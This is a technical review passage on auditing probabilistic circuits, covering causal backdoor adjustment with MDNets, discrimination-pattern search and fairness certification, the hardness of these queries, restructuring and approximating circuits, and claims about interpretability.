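Wang and Kwiatkowska also designed MDNets, circuits that satisfy a given md-vtree by construction. An MDNet arranges its sum nodes in groups whose members have the same scope but cover different values of the labelled variables. At each step up the vtree, a layer either keeps one child's division of these values or combines the divisions of both children. The rest of the structure is random, and training sets only the weights.

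They tested MDNets on data from five Bayesian networks with known causal effects. For each network, they drew 1,000 records, trained an MDNet and computed the backdoor adjustment for one treatment and one outcome. They compared this with counting, which estimates p(y|x,z) from the records that match x and z exactly and uses 0 if none match. The table gives average errors over ten runs.

| Network | Variables in Z | Error of MDNet | Error of counting |
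|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The MDNet method's running time grew about 16-fold from the smallest adjustment set to the largest, while the number of variables in Z grew about 50-fold. Summing explicitly over the 2²⁰² settings of 202 binary variables would be impossible.

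The MDNets were more accurate than counting on the three larger problems, where few records match any given z. On the two smallest, their errors were about 8 and 19 times as large as those from counting. The adjustment was exact in every case, so these errors came from the learned distribution. Counting is a weak baseline when Z is large, and the comparison did not include standard statistical methods for estimating causal effects. Before relying on an adjustment over a few variables, an auditor should compare it with a direct estimate from the data, because a large disagreement may mean that the circuit fits badly.

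## Searching every subgroup for discrimination

A lender can approve men and women at the same average rate and still treat some subgroups of applicants very differently. Comparing two named groups requires only a few marginals, but a claim that the model treats no group unfairly covers every combination of attributes. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) turned this claim into a precise query. The query applies to models that can predict from partial information, as a circuit does by summing out the missing attributes.

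Let d be a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, and call some attributes sensitive, such as sex or race. Let y be some facts about an applicant, and let x be values of one or more sensitive attributes that y leaves out. Together, x and y form a discrimination pattern if

|P(d|x,y) − P(d|y)| > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. The left side is the discrimination score, the amount by which learning x changes the probability of a favourable decision. A model is δ-fair if it has no discrimination pattern.

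### One check, and how many there are

*Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making* (Choi, 2022) gives a small example that we can read as a lending model. The model approves 20% of applicants, and the three attributes are independent given the decision.

| Attribute | Probability if approved | Probability if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to group A (sensitive) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Has a steady job | 0.7 | 0.1 |
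| Owns a home | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For an applicant with a steady job, the probability of approval is 0.14/0.22, or 0.636. If the lender also learns that the applicant is not in group A, the probability falls to 0.028/0.068, or 0.412. The score is 0.225, so this is a discrimination pattern at δ = 0.2.

An auditor could easily miss this effect. If the lender knows nothing else about an applicant, learning the group changes the probability by at most 0.109. If the lender knows about both the job and the home, the change is at most 0.172 (the published figure of 0.167 leaves out applicants who have both). The larger effect appears only when home ownership is unknown, because group membership then also helps predict home ownership. Among applicants with a steady job, 62% own a home, but only 51% of those outside group A do.

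Each check needs only four marginals, but the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A yes-or-no sensitive attribute has five possibilities, since it can appear in x or in y with either value, or be unknown. Any other yes-or-no attribute has three. With two sensitive attributes and eight others, there are (5² − 3²)·3⁸ = 104,976 candidate patterns. With four sensitive attributes and sixteen others, there are about 23 billion. Keeping sensitive attributes out of y would halve the smaller count to 52,488.

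Standard group comparisons can miss discrimination that these checks find. In *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022) trained circuits on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, after altering the data to make it fairer. In one circuit, the gap in favourable decisions between groups was only 0.019, but 659 patterns had scores above 0.05, and the highest was 0.225.

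### Discarding patterns in bulk

Both searches use branch and bound, as the exact solvers for the most probable state do. Each search starts with no facts and repeatedly selects an attribute. It tries adding each value to y, or to x if the attribute is sensitive, and also tries leaving the attribute out. At each step it computes the current pattern's score and an upper bound on the scores of all patterns it could reach by adding more facts. If the bound is no higher than δ, it skips all of those patterns.

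Choi and colleagues worked with naive Bayes classifiers, which treat all attributes as independent given the decision, as in the lending example. The score for a given x then depends on y only through γ = P(d|y):

αγ/(αγ + β(1−γ)) − γ, where α = P(x|d), β = P(x|not d).

For applicants outside group A, α is 0.2 and β is 0.5. The largest possible change is 0.2251, which occurs when γ is about 0.613. The pattern with a steady job has γ = 0.636 and a score of 0.2246, so it almost reaches this bound.

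In a general circuit, the effect of x can depend on y in more complicated ways. Selvam and colleagues therefore bound the two probabilities separately. With u for the values of the remaining attributes, their bound is the larger of

|max_u P(d|x,y,u) − min_u P(d|y,u)| and |min_u P(d|x,y,u) − max_u P(d|y,u)|.

The bound is loose because each probability can use a different u. For applicants outside group A, the second expression compares someone who has neither a job nor a home with someone who has both. The applicant with neither has a 0.009 probability of approval, while the applicant with both has a probability of 0.824 before the lender learns the group. This gives a bound of about 0.81, although no pattern it covers scores above 0.225.

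Computing these extremes requires a circuit with a particular structure. A probability given partial facts is an average of probabilities given complete records, so it is enough to search for the extremes over complete records. The probability of approval is highest where the ratio P(record|d)/P(record|not d) is highest. If the root of the circuit branches on the decision, its two halves represent the two distributions in this ratio. If the halves are also deterministic and compatible, a recursion over pairs of nodes finds the largest ratio in quadratic time. At product nodes it multiplies the children's ratios, and at sum nodes it takes the largest weighted ratio among the pairs of children. A similar recursion finds the smallest ratio.

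The printed recursion can fail if some records are possible under only one decision, because it sets a ratio with a zero denominator to 0. Suppose a model approves applicants who either belong to a group or have a steady job, but not both, and all four combinations are equally likely. For anyone whose job status is known, learning the group moves the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But no record is possible under both decisions, so the recursion returns 0 everywhere, the bound is 0, and the search certifies the model as fair. Before relying on a certificate, the auditor should use the support check described for KL divergence to confirm that both halves of the circuit give nonzero probability to the same records.

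### Whether δ-fairness is hard to decide

Selvam and colleagues call certification "a very hard problem", and Choi refers to the intractability of exact search, but neither proves that deciding δ-fairness is hard. The large number of candidates doesn't prove it either, since the most probable state of a deterministic circuit is also one of exponentially many, and a single pass finds it.

A short reduction from 3-SAT does prove hardness for smooth and decomposable circuits in general. Let z be an assignment to the formula's variables, and let v(z) be the number of clauses it violates. Add one sensitive attribute S and build a circuit with these weights for every z:

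- S=1, approved: 1
- S=1, refused: 9·v(z)
- S=0, approved: 0
- S=0, refused: 1

As before, a mixture with one component per clause computes v(z), and normalizing the weights doesn't change any conditional probability. If z satisfies the formula, the probability of approval is 1/2 given z alone and 1 given z and S=1, so the score is 0.5. If no assignment satisfies the formula, v(z) is always at least 1, so the probability of approval is at most 0.1 whatever the lender knows, and no score can exceed 0.1. The circuit is therefore 0.2-fair exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. This makes deciding δ-fairness coNP-hard, even though the auditor can check any single pattern in linear time.

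This circuit is usually not deterministic, but the problem remains hard even for circuits with the structure that the search requires, such as a naive Bayes classifier. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 1/3, when P(d|y) is also 1/3. With δ set just below 1/3, the classifier is unfair only if some choice of facts brings P(d|y) almost exactly to 1/3. Each fact multiplies the odds of approval by a fixed factor, so after taking logarithms the task is to choose numbers that add up to a given total, which is NP-hard when the numbers have many digits. The hard cases need a very precise δ, so an auditor using a threshold such as 0.1 may never meet one.

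Related fairness questions are also hard, but their proofs concern other definitions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that auditing a broad class of subgroups is as hard as a standard learning problem with no known efficient solution in general, though it notes that heuristics often work in practice. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) finds that auditing remains hard for subgroups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff, even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) proves that testing a property called universal fairness is coNP-complete when no constraints link protected attributes to the others.

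### Finished and unfinished searches

To find the highest-scoring pattern, the search raises its threshold to the best score found so far. If the search finishes, the highest score it found is the smallest δ for which the circuit is δ-fair. The table shows the share of candidates each search examined. Both studies use COMPAS and the income-prediction dataset Adult.

| Dataset | Sensitive + other attributes | Candidate patterns | Examined, naive Bayes | Examined, circuit |
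|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 + 3 | 15 thousand | 0.8% | 37% |
| Income | 2 + 6 | 11 thousand | not tested | 82% |
| Adult | 4 + 9 | 11 million | 0.02% | 76% |
| German credit | 4 + 16 | 23 billion | 0.000007% | not tested |

On Adult, the search examined about 2,600 candidates for naive Bayes and about 8 million for the circuit. The difference in bound tightness probably explains much of this gap, although the two models also learned different distributions.

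Pruning still saved time on COMPAS, where the circuit search took 24 seconds and checking every candidate took 40. If each check took as long as it did in the exhaustive COMPAS run, checking every candidate would take about eight hours on Adult and two years on German credit. The circuits had only 89 to 291 nodes. Larger circuits would slow every check, and would slow computation of the quadratic bound even more.

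An unfinished search proves only that the patterns it found exist. After five seconds on Income, the highest score found by exact search was 0.108, while a sampling method had found a pattern with a score of 0.166. An auditor with a threshold of 0.15 who relied on the unfinished search would have missed a violation. A stopped search could also report the highest bound among its unexplored branches, but with bounds as loose as 0.81, this would seldom rule out a violation there.

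The sampling method, also by Selvam and colleagues, builds a pattern one attribute at a time, favoring additions with high scores, and records every pattern it finds above δ. A refined version also tracks which directions led to high scores in earlier runs. To find the highest-scoring pattern, sampling examined on average 17 to 48 times fewer candidates than exhaustive checking, though the reduction varied widely between runs. In ten minutes on Adult, with δ at 0.1, sampling found 99,578 patterns, while exact search found 30,982. Sampling cannot certify fairness, even if it runs for a long time without finding a pattern.

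### Choosing which patterns to read

An unfair model can have thousands of discrimination patterns, and those with the highest scores may affect almost nobody. In a naive Bayes classifier trained on COMPAS, the highest score was 0.42, for white married women over 30 with a particular legal status. The model gave this combination a probability of 0.02%, or about ten of the dataset's 48,834 records.

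Choi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by a divergence score, which accounts for how many people a pattern affects. It is the smallest KL divergence between the model and a modified model in which the pattern's discrimination score is at most δ. The modification may move probability only between approval and refusal for people who match both x and y. In the lending example with δ = 0.2, moving 0.0024 of probability from refusal to approval is enough, and the divergence score is about 0.00018 nats. On COMPAS, the pattern ranked first by divergence covered married people over 30. Its discrimination score was only 0.19, but its probability was 3.33%.

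Selvam and colleagues add three kinds of summary:

- A minimal pattern remains a pattern whatever further facts the auditor adds, but stops being one if any fact is removed.
- A maximal pattern leaves some attributes unknown, and adding any further facts brings the score down to δ or below.
- A Pareto-optimal pattern is one that no other pattern matches or beats on both score and probability.

One COMPAS circuit had 1,164 patterns at δ = 0.1, of which 28 were Pareto-optimal and none were maximal. Its single minimal pattern, for unmarried people with a low-to-medium supervision level, represented 512 others but left out more than half of the total, so minimal patterns alone are not an adequate summary. The Pareto-optimal patterns are a better starting point, and sampling found 27 of the 38 on COMPAS in three seconds.

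Eliminating a few discrimination patterns can remove many others. Choi and colleagues retrained their COMPAS classifier with constraints on three patterns, which eliminated all 2,695 patterns at δ = 0.1. Accuracy was 0.879, compared with 0.880 without constraints. Selvam and colleagues leave this kind of training for circuits to future work.

### What a certificate covers

If the circuit itself makes the decisions, P(d|y) is its output for an applicant about whom it knows only y. A valid certificate then limits how much disclosing a sensitive attribute can change that output, for any applicant and any set of known facts, even if the circuit describes the population badly. A small change in probability can still change the decision. For example, disclosure could lower an applicant's probability from 0.61 to 0.59, and a lender that requires 0.60 would then refuse them.

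A δ-fair circuit also limits how far a group's approval rate can be from the overall rate, but it computes both rates from its own distribution. Choi and colleagues warn that such guarantees do not extend to an arbitrary population. If the circuit instead models decisions made by loan officers or another program, even the individual scores depend on how well it fits those decisions, and a poor fit can hide a real pattern or create a false one.

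More recent work on other models faces the same issue. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes fairness auditing as a search for the strongest violation, and includes methods that bound group-fairness probabilities for neural networks by repeatedly dividing the possible inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a Bayesian network to describe the population, and advises against fitting it to the neural network's training data. It also suggests that an auditor could choose a demanding population for the test.

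*On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) measured how far changing a person's sensitive attributes could shift a Bayesian network's prediction when every other attribute was known. Across fourteen datasets, predictions were generally less accurate for the people whose predictions could shift the most. On eight datasets, the sensitive attributes had no effect on the learned networks' predictions for any complete record.

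That result does not imply δ-fairness. If group membership affects income and only income affects the decision, membership is irrelevant once the lender knows the income. But when the income is missing, learning an applicant's group can still change the prediction. An auditor should therefore ask whether a fairness certificate covers incomplete records, especially if the lender often decides without all the facts.

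## Rebuilding or replacing a circuit to make a question tractable

When a question is hard to answer on a given circuit, the auditor may be able to change the circuit. Before training, the auditor can ask for the structural properties that the question requires. After training, the auditor can try to convert the circuit into one that has those properties and represents the same distribution. If that fails, the auditor can fit a simpler circuit that approximates the original and query that instead. The first two options can make the circuit enormous, and the last introduces an error that affects the answers to some questions much more than others.

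### Asking for constraints before training

The auditor lists the planned questions, identifies the circuit properties each one needs, and gives the developer a single specification. For example, a lender that wants to compare each year's model with the previous year's should train every year's circuit on the same vtree. Ciotinga and Choi note that leading methods for learning circuits already allow this. If a question needs determinism after some variables are summed out, the specification can use Wang and Kwiatkowska's md-vtree labels.

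Circuits compiled from a Bayesian network are usually deterministic already. Choi and Darwiche (2017), in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, explain that standard compilers reuse the network's own parameters and search only for a graph. A suitable deterministic circuit always exists, but without determinism those parameters may not be enough. For example, the formula "X1 or X2" needs only the parameters 0 and 1. The non-deterministic circuit

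[X1=1]·([X2=0] + [X2=1]) + [X2=1]·([X1=0] + [X1=1])

returns 2 on the state (1,1), because both terms count it. Correcting this without making the circuit deterministic requires some parameter between 0 and 1. Replacing the second term with [X1=0]·[X2=1] makes the circuit deterministic and correct.

Requiring determinism may worsen a learned circuit's fit. The developer can measure this by training one circuit with the constraint and one without, then comparing their average log-likelihoods on records not used in training. The difference estimates how much further the constrained circuit is from the true distribution in KL divergence. If it is 0.5 nats, the constrained circuit assigns a typical record about 61% of the probability that the other circuit does. A large difference suggests that the constraint worsens the fit too much, because an exact answer from a poorly fitted circuit can still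 be badly wrong, as some of the MDNets' causal adjustments were.

### How much larger a deterministic circuit can be

A larger circuit may recover the lost fit, but it may have to be exponentially large. Choi and Darwiche prove this with a function studied by Martin Sauerhoff, defined on an n-by-n grid of binary variables. A grid passes the row test if the count of ones is divisible by 3 in an odd number of its rows. The column test applies the same rule to columns.

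A circuit can carry out the row test by reading the grid one row at a time. It tracks only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of qualifying rows so far is odd, so there are at most six cases at each step. Another small circuit carries out the column test by reading one column at a time. Joining the two under a sum node gives a small, smooth and decomposable circuit that is nonzero exactly on grids that pass at least one test.

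The sum node is not deterministic, because some grids pass both tests. Making it deterministic would require one child to cover only the grids that pass the column test and fail the row test. A circuit that checked both while processing the grid row by row would need to store a count modulo 3 for every column. For a 20-by-20 grid, that is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Choi and Darwiche use an earlier result about logical circuits to show that every other arrangement also grows exponentially in n.

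Negative weights can make some circuits exponentially smaller, but de Colnet and Mengel (2021) prove in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* that they don't make deterministic circuits smaller. In a deterministic circuit, at most one parse tree contributes to the value of each state. That value cannot be negative, so the minus signs in the tree must cancel in pairs, and removing them all leaves the distribution unchanged.

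### Making an existing circuit deterministic

The basic conversion is splitting, a step in the marginal MAP solver of Choi and colleagues. It makes one copy of the circuit for each value of a variable and joins the copies under a new, deterministic root.

Splitting the three-component circuit on X1 and merging the input nodes for X2 gives

0.43·[X1=0]·(0.930·[X2=0] + 0.070·[X2=1]) + 0.57·[X1=1]·(0.053·[X2=0] + 0.947·[X2=1]).

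If each bracket is a single input node, this circuit has six edges, compared with nine in the original. It is deterministic, so max-product now correctly returns (1,1), which has probability 0.57·0.947 = 0.54.

Larger circuits rarely shrink like this. If every split doubled the size, ten splits would turn 100,000 edges into about 100 million. The auditor should record the size after every split. If the size nearly doubles several times in a row while many sum nodes still overlap, the conversion will probably fail. The marginal MAP solver keeps its circuits small by pruning, but the auditor can't do that here because pruning changes the distribution.

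Splitting on every variable in a set Q makes the circuit Q-deterministic, so an auditor who always asks about the same five binary variables needs at most 32 copies of the circuit. No fast method can make every circuit deterministic unless P = NP, because such a method would give a fast way to find the most probable state of any smooth and decomposable circuit. Adding labels for the hidden choices is fast, but it changes the question, as the label Z did in the three-component circuit.

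### Moving a circuit to another vtree

An auditor cannot directly multiply two structured-decomposable circuits with different vtrees, but may be able to rebuild one of them on the other's vtree. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general three-step procedure for doing this.

1. Represent the circuit as a tree-shaped Bayesian network. Each branching of the old vtree gets a hidden variable, whose value identifies the product node in use there.
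2. For each group of variables in the new vtree, find a set of hidden variables that separates the group from all the others. Once these hidden variables are fixed, the group is independent of the rest.
3. Build the new circuit upwards. For each group and each setting of its separating variables, create a sum node that gives the group's distribution under that setting, using the nodes already built for its two subgroups.

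If the circuit has n variables and at most h product nodes for each branching of the old vtree, its size is at most proportional to nh². The new circuit's size is at most proportional to nhᵐ, where m is the largest number of hidden variables that any one step handles together. With n = 100 and h = 10, the original bound is 10,000. The new bound is 100,000 if m = 3, but 10¹⁴ if m = 12.

The auditor can compute m from the two vtrees before building anything, so a large m is an early warning of failure. It is not proof, because the method for choosing separating sets may miss smaller ones, and many of the possible connections may have zero weight.

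The procedure works well for some models of sequences. A hidden Markov model of a borrower's monthly payments has a vtree that splits off one month at a time. Fixing the two hidden variables at the ends of the run from April to June is enough to separate those months from the others. If every group in the new vtree is also a run of consecutive months, m is 3. Zhang and colleagues show that multiplying such a model of size s by a circuit of size t takes time proportional to s²t. The second circuit doesn't have to follow any vtree, but each of its nodes must cover a run of consecutive months.

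The guarantee is much weaker for other vtrees. If both circuits cover only consecutive runs but the first has an arbitrary vtree of depth d, the bound is s^(12d)·t. A binary vtree over 100 variables has a depth of at least 7, so the exponent is at least 84, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

Some conversions will fail with any algorithm. For example, the circuit β from the proof about products becomes exponentially large on any vtree that separates all the a copies from all the b copies. In this procedure, the circuit grows because each pair of copies needs one binary hidden variable.

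When the conversion succeeds, it preserves determinism. In a deterministic circuit, each possible state fixes all the hidden choices, so the children of the new sum nodes cannot overlap. An auditor can therefore use the conversion to prepare two deterministic circuits for an exact KL computation.

### When no vtree gives a small circuit

Choosing a different vtree may not help, because De Colnet and Mengel construct functions for which every structured-decomposable circuit is exponentially large. They start from a graph with one binary variable per vertex. Each edge doubles the function's value if the variable at one or both of its ends is 1.

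If a circuit follows a vtree, we can write it as a sum of products f(X)·h(Y), where X and Y each contain at least a third of the variables. The split is the same in every product, and the number of products is at most the circuit's size. The function's values form a matrix with a row for each setting of X and a column for each setting of Y. Each product contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the circuit's size is at least the rank of the full matrix.

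A single edge between X and Y gives the matrix with rows (1,2) and (2,2), which has rank 2. If m edges cross the split and no other edges join their endpoints, the rank is at least 2^m. De Colnet and Mengel use expander graphs, which have few edges but are so well connected that the number of separate edges crossing every such split grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The circuit's size is therefore exponential for every vtree.

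These functions have small circuits, but the ones in the proof are not decomposable, so an auditor is unlikely to start from one. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) shows that some functions have small decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on any path, but only exponentially large structured-decomposable logical circuits. The same gap applies to probabilistic circuits, because replacing sums with or-gates and products with and-gates turns a circuit into a logical circuit for its support without changing the graph. An auditor can therefore have a small, decomposable and deterministic circuit that has no small equivalent on any vtree.

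### Fitting a simpler circuit

If conversion makes the circuit too large, the auditor can use an approximation instead. If the original circuit is smooth and decomposable, the auditor can sample as many training records from it as needed, train a circuit with the required structure on them, and measure the distance between the two. The average of log p(x) − log q(x) over new samples from the original p estimates the KL divergence from p to the replacement q. The auditor can also estimate the total variation distance by sampling. If the distance stays large as the replacement grows, the approach has failed.

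In *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, Leland and Choi (2025) examine whether tolerating some error avoids the exponential blowup of exact conversion. They measure error with f-divergences, which have the form Σ_x q(x)·f(p(x)/q(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL divergence and total variation distance are both f-divergences.

Their first result is that finding a close approximation is NP-hard for any kind of model with tractable marginals. The proof is a reduction from satisfiability. For a formula F over X1, …, Xn, add a variable Y and define

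F′ = (Y and F) or (not Y and X1 and … and Xn).

F′ has exactly one more satisfying assignment than F. Let p be the uniform distribution over the satisfying assignments of F′. The two-clause formula used earlier has six satisfying assignments, so p(Y=1) = 6/7. If F had one, p(Y=1) would be 1/2, and if it had none, p(Y=1) would be 0.

Suppose a fast procedure could find a model q whose total variation distance from p is below 1/4. Then q(Y=1) would be below 1/4 if F is unsatisfiable and above 1/4 if F is satisfiable, so computing that one marginal would decide whether F is satisfiable. The same argument applies to other divergences that are large whenever total variation is large, such as KL divergence, for which the threshold is 1/8 of a nat.

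The input to this problem is a formula, so the theorem is relevant to an auditor who wants to replace a model without tractable marginals, such as a Bayesian network, but not to one who already has a smooth and decomposable circuit. Leland and Choi also conclude that, unless P = NP, some distributions have no small approximation of this kind. That does not follow from the proof, because a small approximation could exist and still be hard to find.

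### Determinism remains costly when error is allowed

Leland and Choi's second result is closer to the auditor's problem because it starts from a circuit. They state that any deterministic and decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 of the row-and-column mixture must have size exponential in n.

Their proof has a gap because it treats the mixture as almost uniform over the grids that pass at least one test, when grids that pass both tests are twice as probable as those that pass only one. Of the sixteen 2-by-2 grids, four pass both tests and four pass exactly one. The mixture's distance from the uniform distribution over these eight grids is 1/6, and it stays near 1/6 for large n, which is too large to neglect in the proof.

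A different argument proves the result for distances up to 0.01. We scale the mixture so that its average value over all grids is 1. For large n, about a quarter of grids pass both tests and have a value of about 2, and half pass exactly one and have a value of about 1. If we average the values with a minus sign on grids that pass exactly one test, we get about 2/4 − 1/2 = 0. If we first take the square root of every value, the signed average becomes √2/4 − 1/2, or about −0.146.

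Taking the square root of a deterministic circuit doesn't change its graph, so a small deterministic approximation of the mixture would give a small decomposable circuit for the approximate square roots. A distance of 0.01 can change their signed average by at most √0.02, or about 0.141, which is too little to bring it to 0. Any smooth and decomposable circuit is a sum of products over balanced splits of the variables, and each product contributes an exponentially small amount to the signed average. The circuit must therefore contain exponentially many products.

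This is a worst case, so a circuit learned from data may still have a small deterministic approximation. An auditor can find out only by trying to fit one.

### What a bound on the distance guarantees

If the replacement is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the original, then by definition the two circuits' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.01. This is accurate enough for most purposes when the event has a probability of 0.4, such as an applicant having a high income. But if an event has a probability of 0.001 in the original, the replacement could give it any probability from 0 to 0.011, which is eleven times too high.

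*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, the longer version of Leland and Choi's paper, shows that under such a bound the probability of the most probable state is also accurate to within 0.01. Conditional probabilities, however, can be wrong by much more.

For example, suppose 0.1% of applicants live in one district and half of them default. Moving 0.0005 of probability from repayment to default within the district raises its default rate from 50% to 100%. The total variation distance is only 0.0005, a twentieth of the bound.

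The auditor can calculate how serious this problem could be for a given group. If the distance is at most ε and the replacement assigns probability q(e) to the evidence e, the error in any probability conditional on e is at most ε/q(e). The table gives the corresponding limits for several queries, where n is the number of binary variables.

| Quantity | Largest possible error | When ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
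| Probability of any event | ε | 0.01 |
| Average output of a classifier that returns values from 0 to 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| Highest probability of any complete state | ε | 0.01 |
| Probability conditional on e | ε/q(e) | 0.05 if q(e) = 0.2; no useful limit if q(e) ≤ 0.01 |
| Entropy in bits | about nε, plus the entropy of a coin with probability ε | 1.08 bits if n = 100 |

The replacement can return the wrong state even when the limit on the highest probability holds. Suppose the original gives two states probabilities of 0.300 and 0.285, and the replacement gives them 0.291 and 0.294. If all other probabilities are equal, the distance is only 0.009, but the replacement ranks the wrong state first, and the two states could differ in every variable. In general, the state it returns can be up to 2ε less probable under the original than the true optimum. With many variables, even the most probable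 state often has a probability far below 0.01, so the bound then guarantees nothing about the answer.

Discrimination scores and backdoor adjustments depend on conditional probabilities, so a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee accurate results for them either. In particular, a fairness certificate for the replacement does not carry over to the original.

If the auditor has a bound on KL divergence instead, the √(KL/2) rule converts it into a bound on total variation. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 this way, the KL divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats or more, the total variation bound is at least 1 and gives no information.

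If the original circuit is smooth and decomposable, it gives exact marginals and conditional probabilities, so the auditor should use it directly for those. The replacement is more useful for finding a probable state. If the replacement is deterministic, one pass finds its most probable state, which the auditor can then use as a candidate in an exact solver on the original.

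## Judging a claim that a circuit can be inspected

Researchers often call probabilistic circuits transparent, interpretable or trustworthy because they compute answers exactly. Whether these labels are right depends on the audit question. A lender can get a group's default rate from any smooth and decomposable circuit in two passes, but may never manage to prove that the same circuit is fair.

### What researchers have claimed

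Peharz writes that representing the distribution of interest as a circuit gives "the guarantee that we arrive at the correct conclusion". The guarantee covers the queries that the circuit's structure makes tractable. Peharz also warns that inferences from a model that differs too much from reality are worthless. He calls one Bayesian kind of circuit, which recognises the type of data in each column of an unlabelled table, "highly-interpretable" because of both its structure and the queries it can answer.

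The ICLR Blogposts article *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* describes circuits as a component of trustworthy AI. It contrasts approximate guesses about uncertainty with "mathematically guaranteed derivations" and predicts that circuits will bring "deeper interpretability" to live systems. In a 2022 tutorial, Choi and colleagues argued that health care and economic decisions need exact answers, because approximations without guarantees make decisions brittle. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI* calls for models that can answer even unforeseen questions, and proposes using circuits.

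*Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* makes a narrower claim, crediting determinism with "sparse and interpretable routing behavior". This holds for a complete record, because only one parse tree contributes to its probability and an auditor can list every weight and input that produced the number. But when values are missing, several branches can contribute at once.

Some of the broader claims leave out the condition of determinism. Peharz lists KL divergence among the queries that compatible circuits support, and ICLR Blogposts lists it under structured decomposability, but exact KL divergence is #P-hard to compute without determinism. Peharz's list also includes mutual information, which has stricter determinism requirements.

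Exact computation also doesn't make the probabilities right. Training fits the joint distribution, so the conditional probabilities can be badly calibrated, as ICLR Blogposts points out. An auditor can test this on records that the developer held back from training. For each applicant, the circuit computes the probability that income is no higher than the recorded value, given the rest of the record. Over many applicants, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 25% of them fall below 0.1, instead of about 10%, the circuit underestimates the probability of low incomes.

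The same article reports that plain circuits are poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Recognition improved with tractable dropout inference, which computes in one pass how much the output would vary if parts of the circuit were dropped at random.

### Interpretability as the cost of an answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability in a way an auditor can check. It compares two classes of models by how hard it is to answer a given question about them. One class is more interpretable than the other with respect to that question if the question falls in a strictly easier complexity class for its models.

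Their questions concern classifiers with yes-or-no features:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k features reverse the decision?
- Smallest sufficient reason: do some k or fewer of the record's values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are?
- Reason check: does a given set of values guarantee the decision?
- Counting completions: in how many ways can a partly filled record be completed so that the decision is positive?

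The comparison covers three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram branches on one feature at a time and never tests a feature twice on the same path, so decision trees are a special case. A perceptron checks whether a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network. The last column of the table adds smooth and decomposable circuits that approve a record when its probability of approval is at least 1/2.

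| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | at least coNP-hard |
| Reason check | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

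The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP machine could solve if it got instant answers to other NP problems.

The entries for circuits follow from one construction. For a 3-SAT formula, give every assignment a weight of 1 with approval and 2v with refusal, where v is the number of clauses it violates. A satisfying assignment then has an approval probability of 1, and any other has at most 1/3, so the circuit approves exactly the satisfying assignments. On the two-clause formula used earlier, it refuses 000 and 110 and approves the other six. Determining whether any change would get a refused applicant approved therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Checking whether the empty set of values guarantees refusal determines whether the formula is unsatisfiable, and counting the approved completions of a blank record counts its solutions.

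On three of these four questions, general circuits are in the same complexity class as neural networks. In the table, the ranking of the other models also depends on the question. Decision diagrams do better than perceptrons on counting but worse on sufficient reasons. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the textbook example of an interpretable model.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers only the worst case and depends on the chosen questions, and that most definitions of interpretability refer to what people can understand. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour and, more bluntly, calls a model uninterpretable if its explanations are intractable to compute. By that standard, whether a circuit is interpretable would depend on the question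 being asked.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed a decision. It finds that such explanations are often hard to compute, and proves that under certain assumptions they are also hard to approximate. A rule entitling every refused loan applicant to be told the smallest such change could therefore require something that no lender can guarantee.

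An explanation may be useful without being the smallest one. ICLR Blogposts describes a system for chest X-rays that searches for an altered image with a different diagnosis and uses a circuit to keep the alteration plausible. The system balances plausibility against closeness to the original, so it can produce a helpful example without proving that no closer one exists.

### Where circuits beat neural networks

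Circuits have a clear advantage on marginals. A neural classifier learns the probability of the decision given all the features, and Peharz explains that this is not enough to predict some features from others. Neural generative models describe all the variables, but they can seldom compute marginals quickly.

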